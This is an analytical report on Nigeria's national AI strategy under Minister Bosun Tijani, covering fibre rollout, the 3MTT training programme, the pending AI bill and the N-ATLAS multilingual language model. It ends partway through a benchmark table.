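# Bosun Tijani on Nigeria's national AI strategy and AI policy

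## Tijani's career, the ministry's 2023 plan and the training of three million people

Bosun Tijani is a Nigerian technology entrepreneur who has been the country's Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy since August 2023. His ministry leads the government's work on artificial intelligence (AI) in a country of about 230 million people. Under him, the ministry has produced a national AI strategy, backed a language model that handles Nigerian languages, and promised to train three million people in technical skills.

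Tijani earned a degree in economics at the University of Jos in 2002 and a master's in information systems and management at Warwick Business School in 2007. He worked for the International Trade Centre in Geneva and for Hewlett-Packard before he and Femi Longe founded Co-creation Hub (CcHUB) in October 2010. The hub opened in the Yaba district of Lagos a year later. It gives young companies advice, mentoring and some money, and more than 50 start-ups have been based there. In 2015 Tijani announced an investment arm that would put 1 billion naira into start-ups building technology for public services. CcHUB bought Kenya's iHub in September 2019 and opened a design lab in Rwanda the same year. Tijani finished a doctorate in innovation and economic development at the University of Leicester in 2023, and that August President Bola Tinubu made him minister.

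Time magazine put Tijani on its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI. He is still in office. Jeremiah (2026), in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*, reported a speech Tijani gave as minister in early November 2026, and Nnamani (2026), in *FG opens applications for N4bn 3MTT fund*, quoted him as minister a week later.

Tijani shares responsibility for AI policy with other government bodies. The entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies lists the ministry as the strategy's leader and the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) as a key implementing body. NITDA both promotes and regulates the technology sector, and it houses the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research centre. Ministers take major policies for approval to the Federal Executive Council,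 the cabinet that the president chairs. Only the National Assembly, the federal parliament, can make a policy law.

### The blueprint of October 2023

Two months into the job, Tijani published his ministry's (FMCIDE) plan for 2023 to 2027, *Accelerating our Collective Prosperity through Technical Efficiency* (2023). Its argument is based on the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model in growth economics in which a country's output depends on its labour, its capital and a multiplier for how efficiently it uses them. A government can increase output by adding workers and machines or by raising the multiplier, and the plan focuses on using technology to raise the multiplier. A later chapter cites Tijani's doctoral thesis for the idea that innovation grows out of networks that cross borders.

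The plan has five pillars: knowledge; policy; infrastructure; innovation, entrepreneurship and capital; and trade. Most of its targets have a number and a date. Broadband penetration was to rise from about 50% to 70% by the end of 2025. The share of rural Nigerians without a connection was to fall from 61% to under 20% by 2027, and yearly investment in Nigerian start-ups was to grow from about $1 billion to $5 billion. The ministry also planned to train three million early and mid-career people by the end of 2027, keep half of them in Nigeria and help the other half find work abroad, preferably remote.

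The ministry's 2023 plan contains two conflicting targets for digital literacy in 2027. In the text, the ministry sets a goal of 95% by 2030 and promises "70% of this target" by 2027, or 66.5% of the population. In the list of measures a page later, it promises 70% of the population by 2027. Tijani has since accepted the higher figure in interviews.

The blueprint devotes about a page to AI, which commits the ministry to write a national strategy for using AI "in an inclusive and responsible manner". The ministry aims to make Nigeria one of the world's top ten places for training AI models and for AI talent, and a leader in making AI datasets more inclusive. Its two measures are a rise from 96th to the top 50 in AI readiness by 2030 and more than 50,000 jobs in the AI industry. The text gives 2030 as the deadline for the jobs, but the graphic beside it gives 2026. The blueprint's research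 targets include ranking in the top quarter worldwide for research in AI and five other technologies. The nine policy initiatives it lists include an AI strategy but no AI law.

### Fibre as a condition for AI

Tijani usually starts with cables when he explains what AI needs. In the November 2026 speech that Jeremiah reported, he named five foundations a country needs to benefit from AI, and put connectivity first, ahead of computing power, data, skills and institutions. He had explained why in geopolitique.eu's *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024): people who can't get online can't become digitally literate, and many Nigerians can't get online. He also thinks developing countries see connectivity too narrowly, as people talking to people, when much of the economic gain comes from connecting machines, such as sensors in mines, on farms and in forests.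 AI systems that use data from these sensors need the same cables.

In the blueprint, the ministry promised 95,000 km of new fibre. Project BRIDGE, which followed, is meant to add at least 90,000 km. According to the World Bank (2025), that would extend the national backbone, the long-distance network that local providers depend on, from 35,000 to 125,000 km. It would also connect 38,800 public schools and 16,900 health facilities. In Tijani's first months, the ministry set out to connect all 774 local government headquarters as a stopgap. He has also pointed to the government's own satellite as a way to connect hard-to-reach places.

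The ministry's explainer, *What is Project BRIDGE* (FMCIDE), puts the cost at $2 billion, while the World Bank puts it at $1.6 billion. The World Bank is lending $500 million. *Overview of the Project Bridge Strategic Blueprint, Implementation Status, and Policy Roadmap* (Ladan, 2026) lists another $200 million from the African Development Bank, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) is to lend up to $100 million. These loans to the Nigerian state total about $800 million, so most of a $2 billion budget must come from elsewhere, chiefly private investors. Those investors will own at least 51% of the company that builds and runs the network, and the government will own between 25% and 49%. According to Techsoma Africa, the government chose a minority stake to avoid the high costs and right-of-way disputes that have affected state-led construction in Nigeria.

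The World Bank pays out the loan only as Nigeria meets milestones. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria lands $126m European backing for national fibre project* (2026), $6 million is due in 2026 to set up the company and $155 million in 2027, once it is running. Less than a third of the loan is therefore due before the blueprint's period ends.

Construction has only recently begun. Techpoint Africa observed that Nigeria had spent more than two years announcing the project in one form or another. In August 2026, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported Tijani as saying that the financing and contracts were in place and that crews would start laying cable within weeks. Tanner's *Nigeria starts work on Project BRIDGE fibre network* describes the groundbreaking in the northern state of Katsina that formally began construction. That September, Tijani told Onukwue (2026), in *Nigeria set to complete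 $2B fiber optic rollout in 3 years*, that the work would take three years instead of the five first planned. Even on that schedule, the network would be complete around 2029, whereas the blueprint's goal was to reach three quarters of the national fibre target by the end of 2027.

### Three million technical talents

The training programme is the easiest of Tijani's promises to check because it has a single headline number and a deadline. The ministry launched the Three Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT) in late 2023. Applicants register online, and the programme selects fellows from among them. TechCabal's *Can 3MTT turn Nigeria into a global tech talent powerhouse?* (2024) followed one fellow, Aliyu, through the cybersecurity track. Her training lasted three months and began with self-paced introductory courses on commercial platforms such as Coursera and AltSchool. The programme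 also uses about 200 learning centres around the country.

The programme was to grow in three steps, which the organisers call 1-10-100. The first step was 1% of the target, or 30,000 people, and the programme took on 31,270. The next step would bring the total to 300,000 fellows, and the last to three million in 2027. The news site Techeconomy puts the second cohort at 270,000 people and the third at 90,000, but it is unclear whether the 300,000 total includes the third. In January 2026 Tijani described the programme up to then as a pilot, according to TechAfrica News' *Nigeria’s 3MTT Programme Trains Over 135,000 Citizens, Enters Scale-Up Phase* (2026).

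Officials and newspapers often run registrations, places and completed training together. The latest totals come from the ministry's statement in YNaija's *Federal Ministry Opens 3MTT Delivery Network, with N4 Billion in Partner Funding* (2026), and the internship count from NCAIR (2026), in an official review of the AI strategy's first two years. Set apart, they look like this:

| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
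|---|---|---|
| People registered on the platform, November 2026 | more than 1.8 million | YNaija |
| Places in the first three cohorts | 300,000 to 390,000 | Techeconomy |
| People trained in the first three cohorts, January 2026 | more than 135,000 | TechAfrica News |
| People trained in four cohorts and the DeepTech programme, November 2026 | 179,000 | YNaija |
| Fellows in paid internships, April 2026 | more than 3,000 | NCAIR |

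3MTT has trained about 6% of its target of three million people. In the first three cohorts, fewer than half of the announced places led to a trained person. Either many places stayed empty or many fellows dropped out, but the published counts are not detailed enough to tell which. To reach three million by the end of 2027, the programme would have to train more than 200,000 people a month. It added at most 44,000 in total between January and November 2026. The ministry also says that more than 300,000 Nigerians have "benefited", but that figure includes people who only used its community resources, so it is not the same as the 300,000 fellows of the second step.

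The record on employment is weaker. The 3,000 internships, which the European Union and the United Nations Development Programme help pay for, equal roughly 2% of the number of people trained by then. In its review, NCAIR also credits 3MTT and a partner scheme with linking 15,000 graduates to jobs, but the sources it cites are a newspaper article on the government "eyeing" 15,000 jobs and a post in which Tijani announced a partnership. Both seem to describe a target. The review's summary page gives "20,000+ placements & mentorships", which combines people who got work with people who got advice. Some graduates will have found jobs on their own, and the programme may well have helped them, but none of these figures measures that.

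A modest share of this training appears to be in AI. 3MTT teaches data science and AI alongside software engineering, cybersecurity and other subjects, and the ministry's totals don't separate them. Nairametrics (2025) noted that some of the courses teach people to use technology in other jobs rather than build it. The clearest AI component is DeepTech Ready, which Google's charitable arm funds and the non-profit Data Science Nigeria delivers. It had trained more than 16,500 people by April 2026 in subjects such as deep learning and computer vision. If this is the DeepTech programme in the ministry's November total, it accounts for about a tenth of that total. Yet the same official review lists all 135,000 3MTT trainees among the "700K+" Nigerians it calls "AI-trained". The review also includes a much smaller scheme, in which Ogun State and the Bosun Tijani Foundation gave 100 AI engineers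 and developers a stipend and six months of full-immersion training. Some of them later won 3MTT's national hackathon.

The ministry in effect conceded the point about jobs in November 2026, when it said in a statement that the fifth cohort would move 3MTT away from "simply expanding training numbers". Employers with vacancies, their own or their clients', will list the skills they need, help choose the fellows and train them for those posts. The programme will then pay the employers based on verified results. Other training organisations can join the network without this funding and get access to a talent register and data on what employers want.

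This is a better design than paying for attendance, and it should produce the employment figures that the first four cohorts lack. But it is small, as the ministry has set aside only about 4 billion naira for the fifth and sixth cohorts (some $2.8 million at the exchange rate the EBRD used for its fibre loan). The money for the fifth comes from the European Union, Denmark and the MacArthur Foundation, and employers had until 30 November to apply, so there are no results yet. Three core partners had earlier pledged more than 6 billion naira to 3MTT, and Tijani has pushed for an endowment to keep it going under later governments, as UrbanGeekz (2026) reported. Tijani has kept the target of three million by 2027, but a programme that pays only for proven jobs will probably grow more slowly than one that pays for courses, which makes reaching the target even less likely.

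### What Tijani expects AI to do to jobs

Tijani argues for training so many people because he believes AI will add jobs in Nigeria. In the global North, he told geopolitique.eu, people fear losing their jobs to AI, whereas "in our case, we are creating more jobs with it." He gave the example of a farm he owns, where probes send readings by satellite. Young graduates have moved to the countryside to fly the drones, handle the images and keep the connection running, all jobs that did not exist before. He expects something similar in schools and clinics, where AI would fill gaps left by Nigeria's shortage of professionals.

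The logic holds best where no person would otherwise do the work. A pupil without a teacher loses nothing by getting a lesson from software, and a farm with very low yields has a lot to gain from better information. But one farm whose owner can afford drones and satellite links is weak evidence of what AI can do for the millions of smallholders who can't. Tijani also did not estimate how many jobs AI would create or remove across the economy.

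AI poses a harder problem for 3MTT itself. The blueprint depended on sending 1.5 million trainees into the global market, mostly as remote workers, but AI systems are learning to do the early-career software and data work they would do. Foreign employers who automate that work will need fewer juniors in Lagos as well as in London. The farm example doesn't resolve this problem, because it concerns jobs inside Nigeria.

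Tijani does see a danger in AI. In remarks reported by National Economy, he said it "is going to exacerbate the gaps and differences between nations" in productivity, and that Nigeria is starting slightly behind. On that view, the worst outcome for Nigerian workers is that other countries adopt AI and theirs doesn't. In the November speech, he said the state can lay the foundations, but businesses have to build the growth on top of them.

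## The National AI Strategy and the law meant to follow it

The 2023 blueprint committed the ministry to an AI strategy but not to an AI law. The ministry had a draft strategy within a year and published the final version in September 2025. Nigeria has no law on AI, and the bill that would come closest to one, which the ministry proposed in 2024, is still before the National Assembly.

### How the ministry wrote the strategy

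In 2023 the ministry announced in a white paper that it would seek out leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world and ask them to help write the strategy. A workshop followed from 15 to 18 April 2024, the same month Tijani announced a Nigerian language model. According to the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the draft that came out of the workshop that August, more than 120 people from Nigeria and abroad split into eight groups covering talent, research, adoption in particular sectors, policy, infrastructure, international collaboration, ethics, and safety and regulation. Each group set goals, chose initiatives to meet them and drew up a roadmap with timelines, indicators and a named owner for each initiative.

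The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with a list of contributors and their employers. It credits Tijani with the "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, NCAIR's national director, with the "modelling". About 50 of the 151 entries are people at universities, and roughly half of those work outside Nigeria, so the call to the diaspora did bring people in. Among the technology companies, Huawei has seven entries, Microsoft and Meta five each, Amazon three and Google two. Awarri, the Nigerian start-up behind the government's language model, has four, Tijani's old company CcHUB has two, and the data protection regulator has one. Paradigm Initiative, which campaigns for digital rights, and Citizens' Gavel, which works on access to justice, have none, although the ministry had put both on its map of the country's AI sector.

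The draft strategy includes some of the companies' thinking. In it, the ministry names a Google report, *AI Sprinters*, as a guide. The report's first recommendation is that governments adopt "cloud-first policies", and Google sells cloud services. But the ministry also proposes measures that Google and Microsoft are unlikely to have asked for. It wants national computing centres and a preference for AI hardware and software made in Nigeria, so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers.

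### What the August 2024 draft proposed

The ministry's vision is for Nigeria to be "a global leader in harnessing the transformative power of AI". Its three objectives are economic growth and competitiveness, social development and inclusion, and technological leadership. The strategy groups its measures under five pillars.

| Pillar | Main measures in the draft |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | National high-performance computing centres; AI clusters that draw less than half their power from the grid; tax breaks for investors |
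| Ecosystem | Alliances with foreign laboratories; incentives for foreign experts to work in Nigeria; start-up accelerators |
| Adoption | AI plans for individual sectors; data standards; a research fund; training |
| Responsible and ethical development | An AI Ethics Expert Group; national ethical principles; an ethics assessment before deployment |
| Governance | An independent regulator; national AI principles; a policy framework; a risk management framework |

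Few of these measures have numerical targets. The largest one with a target is a plan to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women, and so cut unemployment by five percentage points. By the draft's population shares, about 28% of Nigerians, or some 64 million people, are between 15 and 29. Even if only half of them are in the workforce, the plan would have to train more than 20 million people, over a hundred times the number 3MTT has trained so far.

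In its draft, the ministry is more cautious about jobs than Tijani has been in interviews. It cites a World Economic Forum projection that the world would lose 83 million jobs and gain 69 million over five years, and warns that Nigeria's job market may be slow to absorb displaced workers. It therefore proposes a study of which occupations are most exposed. It also suggests legal reforms, including retraining, tailored unemployment benefits and shorter working hours.

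The AI Ethics Expert Group would bring together people from universities, industry, government and civil society to advise on ethical principles. The ministry suggests "decoloniality" and "solidarity" alongside more familiar principles such as transparency. The regulator would enforce the principles, settle disputes and review how organisations use AI. The draft gives both bodies a role in overseeing deployment but doesn't specify who decides if they disagree.

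Its treatment of data protection is also thin. The ministry writes that the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts". Yet section 37 of the act gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, which is about as close as a general data law comes to addressing AI. The draft omits this right from its list of the parts of the act that bear on AI.

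### The risks the draft names and the ones it plans for

The ministry took its framework for managing risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which offers it as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Under the framework's four functions, an organisation assigns responsibility for risk ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests it ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). The draft has a section called "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria", but it only describes the framework and doesn't assign any of the four functions to a Nigerian body.

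The ministry then charts 25 risk factors by probability and impact. Most are commercial or social, such as job displacement, loss of privacy and difficulty measuring return on investment. The chart also includes existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it), an AI arms race, and goal alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended).

The draft has no specific countermeasure for any of these three. Its mitigation table covers six risks, nearly all of them threats to the strategy itself: too little money, too few skilled people, public distrust, data breaches, slow uptake by companies and technology that changes too fast. The entry on distrust is about bias and privacy. Elsewhere the ministry recommends testing, monitoring and human oversight of AI in general, but makes no one responsible for them. The closest thing to a countermeasure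 is the promised national risk management framework, with protocols for "safety and security risks", which could cover misaligned systems if whoever writes it includes them.

Nigeria can do little alone about an arms race or human extinction, because the companies building the most capable systems are elsewhere. It is reasonable for the ministry to take those subjects to the AI summits instead. Goal alignment is more practical because it affects buyers as well as builders. A government office that gives an AI agent access to its files needs some assurance that the agent will follow its instructions, and NITDA has been considering such agents for its internal work.

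### The empty chapter and the final version

The draft's implementation chapter consists of four headings with no text under them: governance structure, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and funding. The workshop groups had supposedly produced timelines, indicators and owners for their initiatives, so the ministry either left that work out or didn't think it was ready to print. Readers couldn't tell from the draft what the strategy would cost, who would pay for it or which measure would come first. The ministry rated a funding shortfall as only moderately likely, although in the same draft it put Nigeria's research spending at about 0.2% of GDP, against a world average of 2.2%.

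Blank headings are acceptable in a draft, and the ministry took comments on this one until January 2025, but it seems to have revised the text only lightly. The OECD's entry on the final version, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*, lists the same three objectives, five pillars and 70% skills target. The period moved from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, count 34 implementation strategies, up from 32 in the draft. The later part of the final version's reference list still includes web pages last consulted on 13 June 2024, fifteen months before publication.

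The OECD entry records a mechanism for monitoring implementation and an evaluation that is planned but has not happened. According to BusinessDay's Folake Balogun, the *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* report praised Nigeria's implementation, including its multilingual AI models, but found that the strategy fell short on committed financing.

The two oversight bodies have not been set up either. In August 2026 Buza and Taha still described the ethics group as something the government aims to establish, and the independent regulator exists only as a proposal. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) lists activity on responsible AI, but much of it is the work of other organisations, such as a University of Lagos policy on AI in academia and training in safe and ethical AI by a non-profit, AI Safety Nigeria. These efforts are useful, but they don't give anyone the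 power to order a company to withdraw a harmful product.

### Whether the strategy is in force

Accounts differ on when the strategy began. Tijani announced its launch in Lagos in April 2025, at the unveiling of the Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Collective. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, described the group as a community of practice that would support the strategy's implementation. The ministry published the final text five months later. In March 2026, Emenike (2026) reported in *Tijani* that the strategy was ready for rollout and that the National Assembly would probably give final approval within weeks. NCAIR's review, published the following month, already covered two years of results, which dates the strategy's start to the workshop.

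These reports are consistent if the strategy is a policy, not a law. The ministry can publish and act on a policy without the National Assembly's approval, and it has done both. Buza and Taha call the strategy non-binding, and their survey of AI measures before the Assembly, current to July 2026, doesn't include it. The Assembly's approval would add political weight and might make it harder for a later minister to drop the strategy, but it would impose no duties on companies or government offices unless it took the form of an act.

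### The bill that would regulate AI

In its draft of the strategy, Tijani's ministry warns that too many rules, or overly rigid ones, can stop developers from introducing new products. It cites Britain's experiments with regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

More recently, the ministry stepped in after the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), which regulates telecoms, wrote a code requiring internet providers to notify the commission before they deploy AI that affects network management or dealings with customers. The code was to apply from August 2026. In July, as Buza and Taha note, the ministry directed that the regulatory status quo should hold for internet platforms and other cross-cutting digital issues until there was a harmonised national policy. The NCC had not said by then whether it would postpone the code. Tijani's ministry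 evidently prefers one national framework to separate rules from each regulator.

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is meant to provide much of the legal framework for the strategy. Most of the bill concerns electronic government. It would give digital signatures and contracts the same legal weight as paper ones and require public bodies to digitise their services. A smaller part covers AI and would create Nigeria's first general legal duties for AI systems.

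According to Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, the bill would require AI systems in both the public and private sectors to be fair, transparent, secure and non-discriminatory, with a human able to oversee them. Developers and deployers would have to manage risk in proportion to the harm a system could do. In Adaramola's reading, the bill leaves it to NITDA to sort systems into risk classes. NITDA would write regulations that take account of a system's purpose, how widely people use it, how likely and how severe the harm is, whether its effects can be reversed and how autonomously it operates. The bill also provides for a sandbox for testing new products.

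NITDA would enforce these rules. It could audit companies, accredit outside auditors, order corrections and suspend a system that posed an imminent risk. It could also fine a company up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or up to 2% of its gross revenue in Nigeria in the previous year. The percentage allows a larger fine once that revenue passes 500 million naira (roughly $370,000). The fixed sum would have little effect on a large company, so deterring multinationals would depend almost entirely on NITDA using the percentage.

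The strategy calls for an independent regulator, but NITDA answers to Tijani's ministry. NITDA also helps to build AI services for the government through NCAIR, so it would sometimes have to judge its own work. There are still practical reasons to choose NITDA, since it already has staff and experience in reviewing government technology, and a new body would need money that the strategy hasn't secured. Those reasons would be stronger if the bill gave another body the job of checking the government's own systems, but Adaramola mentions only a duty to cooperate with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission on data law.

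Legislators have proposed alternatives. A Senate bill of February 2025 would create a National AI Commission, and a House of Representatives bill merging four earlier proposals would create a National AI Regulatory Authority. Either might come closer to the independent body in the strategy, depending on who appoints its members and who controls its budget.

The exact stage of the ministry's bill is unclear. Buza and Taha record only a first reading in both chambers, in July 2024. But THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reports that Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, said in July 2026 that the bill had passed its second reading, was in its third, and would become law within weeks. Salisu is closer to the process, so he is probably right about the stage, at least for the Senate. His forecast was wrong,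 as by early December there was still no report that the bill had passed or that the president had signed it.

The bill's text may also have changed. Salisu said the committee amended it in 2024 and again in 2026, the second time to match a UN convention on cybercrime, and that it now puts AI systems into "about four or five" categories, each with different requirements. That doesn't match Adaramola's account of a bill without risk classes. Companies preparing for the law can't yet be sure which version they will face.

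### AI services ahead of the rules

Meanwhile the government has started using AI. In May 2026 it unveiled GovGuide Nigeria, a text and voice assistant that helps people find and use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The company Publica AI built it with the ministry, NCAIR and Meta. NITDA had released its own AI plan in March 2025. The 18-month plan was meant to halve the time the agency spends processing documents and get 80% of its staff using AI tools. Other possible uses in the plan include having AI write first drafts of regulations and having AI agents coordinate work between departments.

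Glory Chidera Madueke objects to this order of events in an African Arguments analysis, republished by allAfrica as *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), arguing that Nigeria is bringing in its regulators after the systems are running. Madueke warns that at the scale of Nigerian government, a single fault could affect millions of people. More than 100 million Nigerians have a national identity number, and the national safety-net programme has supported over eight million households. Ochube made a stronger claim in *Ambition without architecture* (June 2026), writing that the lack of binding AI legislation is "bound to cause immeasurable and escalating harm".

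GovGuide is a fairly mild example because it gives people information and does not decide who gets a benefit. A wrong answer is more likely to cause a wasted trip than a lost income. Nigeria also already has some relevant law. Section 37 of the Data Protection Act lets people demand human intervention in automated decisions and contest the result. A directive that took effect in September 2025 also requires organisations that use AI to process personal data to test it in a low-risk setting first, monitor it afterwards and withdraw it if they can't reduce the risks enough.

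Madueke's better evidence comes from the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's 2024 annual report, which said that many organisations seem to ignore the requirement to involve a real human in the decision, a habit it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". The commission also strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. A new AI act would have the same problem unless the body enforcing it had the staff and the will to bring cases. This counts against Ochube's emphasis on legislation, because Nigeria already has a binding rule on automated decisions and lenders seem to be breaking it.

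Nigeria is not unusually late. Buza and Taha compared it with eight other African countries, including Kenya, Egypt and South Africa, and none of the nine had a comprehensive AI law. South Africa withdrew its draft policy after it turned out to cite nonexistent sources. Even the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

The pending bill is the closest the government has come to answering its critics. Salisu called it an "enabling framework" and conceded that a 78-page document could not be flawless. Madueke wants public bodies to hire people who can test AI systems, and to sign contracts that let the government inspect the systems it buys and trace the causes of errors. Since February 2025, federal bodies have needed NITDA's approval to buy any AI-enabled system worth 10 million naira or more. NITDA could probably make inspection rights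 a condition of that approval now, without waiting for the bill.

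## The Nigerian language model and the money for AI research

At the April 2024 workshop on the AI strategy, Tijani also announced that Nigeria would have its own large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of text to produce language by predicting it. The best-known models come from American companies and work better in English than in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

### Why foreign models struggle with Nigerian languages

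A language model learns a language from examples, which its developers collect mostly from the web. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but little of the web is written in these languages, so a model has fewer examples of each word and construction and learns them less reliably.

In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose in Nigerian languages. They wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, and asked eight models these questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. For the two Western countries, average accuracy fell from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yoruba. The loss was smaller in Hausa and Igbo, which have more Wikipedia articles than Yoruba in the study's ranking of web text.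 Pidgin has the fewest articles, about 1,600, but showed the smallest loss, probably because the models can read much of it as English.

The models' bigger problem was a lack of facts about Nigeria. They answered only 20% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and 11% in Yoruba. Letting them reply in English to questions in Nigerian languages barely helped, so in most cases they couldn't answer in any language. The gap is mainly in statistics. When the researchers tested their best model in English on all 54 African countries, it scored 98% on politics and 96% on culture but 26% on statistics. A Nigerian model therefore needs facts about the country as well as its languages.

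Speech recognition also introduces errors. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tested Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 500 recordings of Nigerian-accented English. The model's word error rate was 28.9%. It got at least one name wrong in more than half of the recordings that contained one, and a voice assistant that searches for the wrong name will usually find the wrong answer.

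*WaxalNet* (2026) reports that when transcribing Yoruba, Whisper sometimes replaces slang it doesn't recognise with a similar-sounding English word. Another speech recogniser, MMS-1B, handles Yoruba's tone marks better but deletes or garbles the English words that speakers mix in, such as "market".

### What Tijani announced

*AI workshop* (Akintaro, 2024) reported that Tijani said the model would learn accented English and five low-resource languages (languages with little digital text or recorded speech). More than 7,000 fellows from the 3MTT programme would help. *Meet The Small Startup Behind Nigeria’s Multilingual AI Model* (Keenan, 2024) listed the five languages as Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and Pidgin. The partners were NITDA, NCAIR, the Lagos start-up Awarri and data.org, which CoinGeek described as an initiative of Mastercard and the Rockefeller Foundation. Tijani called the announcement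 a launch, but Awarri had only begun to collect the data. The model came out 17 months later.

The language model's budget is unclear. TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* (2025) put its seed funding at $3.5 million. TVC News had earlier reported the same sum as support for Nigeria's AI work as a whole, made up of $1.5 million in direct funding and $2 million that the company 21st Century Technologies put into a pilot. The earlier account is more convincing because it breaks the figure down. If it is right, the model's share is unknown.

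Tijani argued for the project on the grounds that a country without its own model would fall behind. In September 2025 he recalled being "extremely bullish" that Nigeria's only way forward was "to have our own foundational model", meaning a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Later that month he presented the finished model in New York during the UN General Assembly, calling it "a national commitment to unity, inclusion, and global contribution".

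### How Awarri and NCAIR built N-ATLAS

Silas Adekunle and Eniola Edun founded Awarri in 2019. Adekunle had made MekaMon, a toy robot that Apple sold in its shops. In 2023 the company opened a lab in Lagos where more than 100 workers collect and label data.

Work on the model began with collecting speech. In April 2024 Awarri launched LangEasy, an app that let anyone with a smartphone contribute recordings and text. Awarri wanted 24,000 hours of audio at first and eventually as many as 500,000. By July 2024 it had engaged more than 500 fellows from 3MTT as data collectors, according to Nairametrics (2024). It is unclear whether it ever reached the 7,000 Tijani had promised. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) reported that thousands of Nigerians recorded samples in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Pidgin. Awarri's team then cleaned, transcribed and annotated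 the recordings.

There appears to be no public record of whether Awarri paid these contributors, how much it paid them, or how many hours of speech it collected. The first target was ambitious, given that NCAIR counted just over 6,000 hours of Nigerian speech data from all sources in April 2026. LangEasy is not among the collections NCAIR listed.

Awarri built the text model from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which the American company Meta trained and lets others download. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Awarri fine-tuned the model by showing it sample instructions with good answers and adjusting the parameters so that it produced similar answers. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch.

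Awarri's model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, lists about 392 million tokens (word fragments) of training data, from roughly 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Awarri gathered existing datasets, translated material with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, and generated more from Nigerian news sites. People checked and cleaned the translations. The LangEasy recordings seem to have mattered mainly for the speech models, since the card credits the contributors but doesn't list recordings among the text model's sources.

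Machine translation quickly produced hundreds of thousands of examples, but a model that learns Yoruba from Google's or OpenAI's translations will pick up any awkward phrasing that the checkers miss.

N-ATLAS also includes four speech recognisers, for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. The Hausa recogniser is a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Whisper Small, according to NCAIR's *Hausa ASR*. It has 244 million parameters and transcribes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time.

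### Promised and released

The September 2025 release covers three of the five promised languages, plus accented English. Ibibio is missing even though people had made recordings in it. TechCabal reported that Awarri had also just released a Pidgin model, but the N-ATLAS terms of use do not include a Pidgin model.

Tijani first wanted a foundation model, but N-ATLAS builds on models from other companies. Meta did the basic training of the text model, and OpenAI did the same for at least the Hausa speech recogniser. Awarri rented its computing power from Amazon and Google. Awarri's Itua Aizehi nevertheless described the project as a matter of "sovereignty".

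That claim is partly right. Anyone who has downloaded N-ATLAS can run it in Nigeria, and Meta can't switch it off or see what people ask it. Afolabi and colleagues ran it on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a university department or a small company could afford. But Nigeria has not shown that it can build such a model from scratch. If Meta stopped releasing its models, Awarri would need to build a stronger successor on another company's model.

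The licence limits N-ATLAS more than its origin does. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy called the model "open-source" in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*. Open-source licences normally let anyone use the software for any purpose, but under the N-ATLAS terms, an organisation with more than 1,000 active users in a 30-day period needs a commercial licence from Awarri, in partnership with the ministry. Anyone who renames the model must add "Powered by Awarri". Bilesanmi Faruk, an education start-up's technology chief, told TechCabal that models like N-ATLAS could serve rural classrooms without expensive fees to foreign providers, but a handful of schools would be enough to reach the 1,000-user cap.

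### How well it works

Awarri had people rate the model's answers out of five. Two outside groups have since run tests that others can repeat. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, compares N-ATLAS with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 on AfroBench-LITE. AfroBench-LITE covers seven kinds of task, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. A year later, Afolabi and colleagues included N-ATLAS in their test of Nigerian statistics.

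| Language | N-ATLAS, human rating out of 5 (Awarri) | Llama 3, AfroBench-LITE (Hugging Face) | N-ATLAS, AfroBench-LITE (Hugging Face) | N-ATLAS, Nigerian statistics, % (Afolabi and colleagues) | GPT-5.6, Nigerian statistics, % (Afolabi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 15 | 28 |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 12 | 29 |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 6 | 31 |
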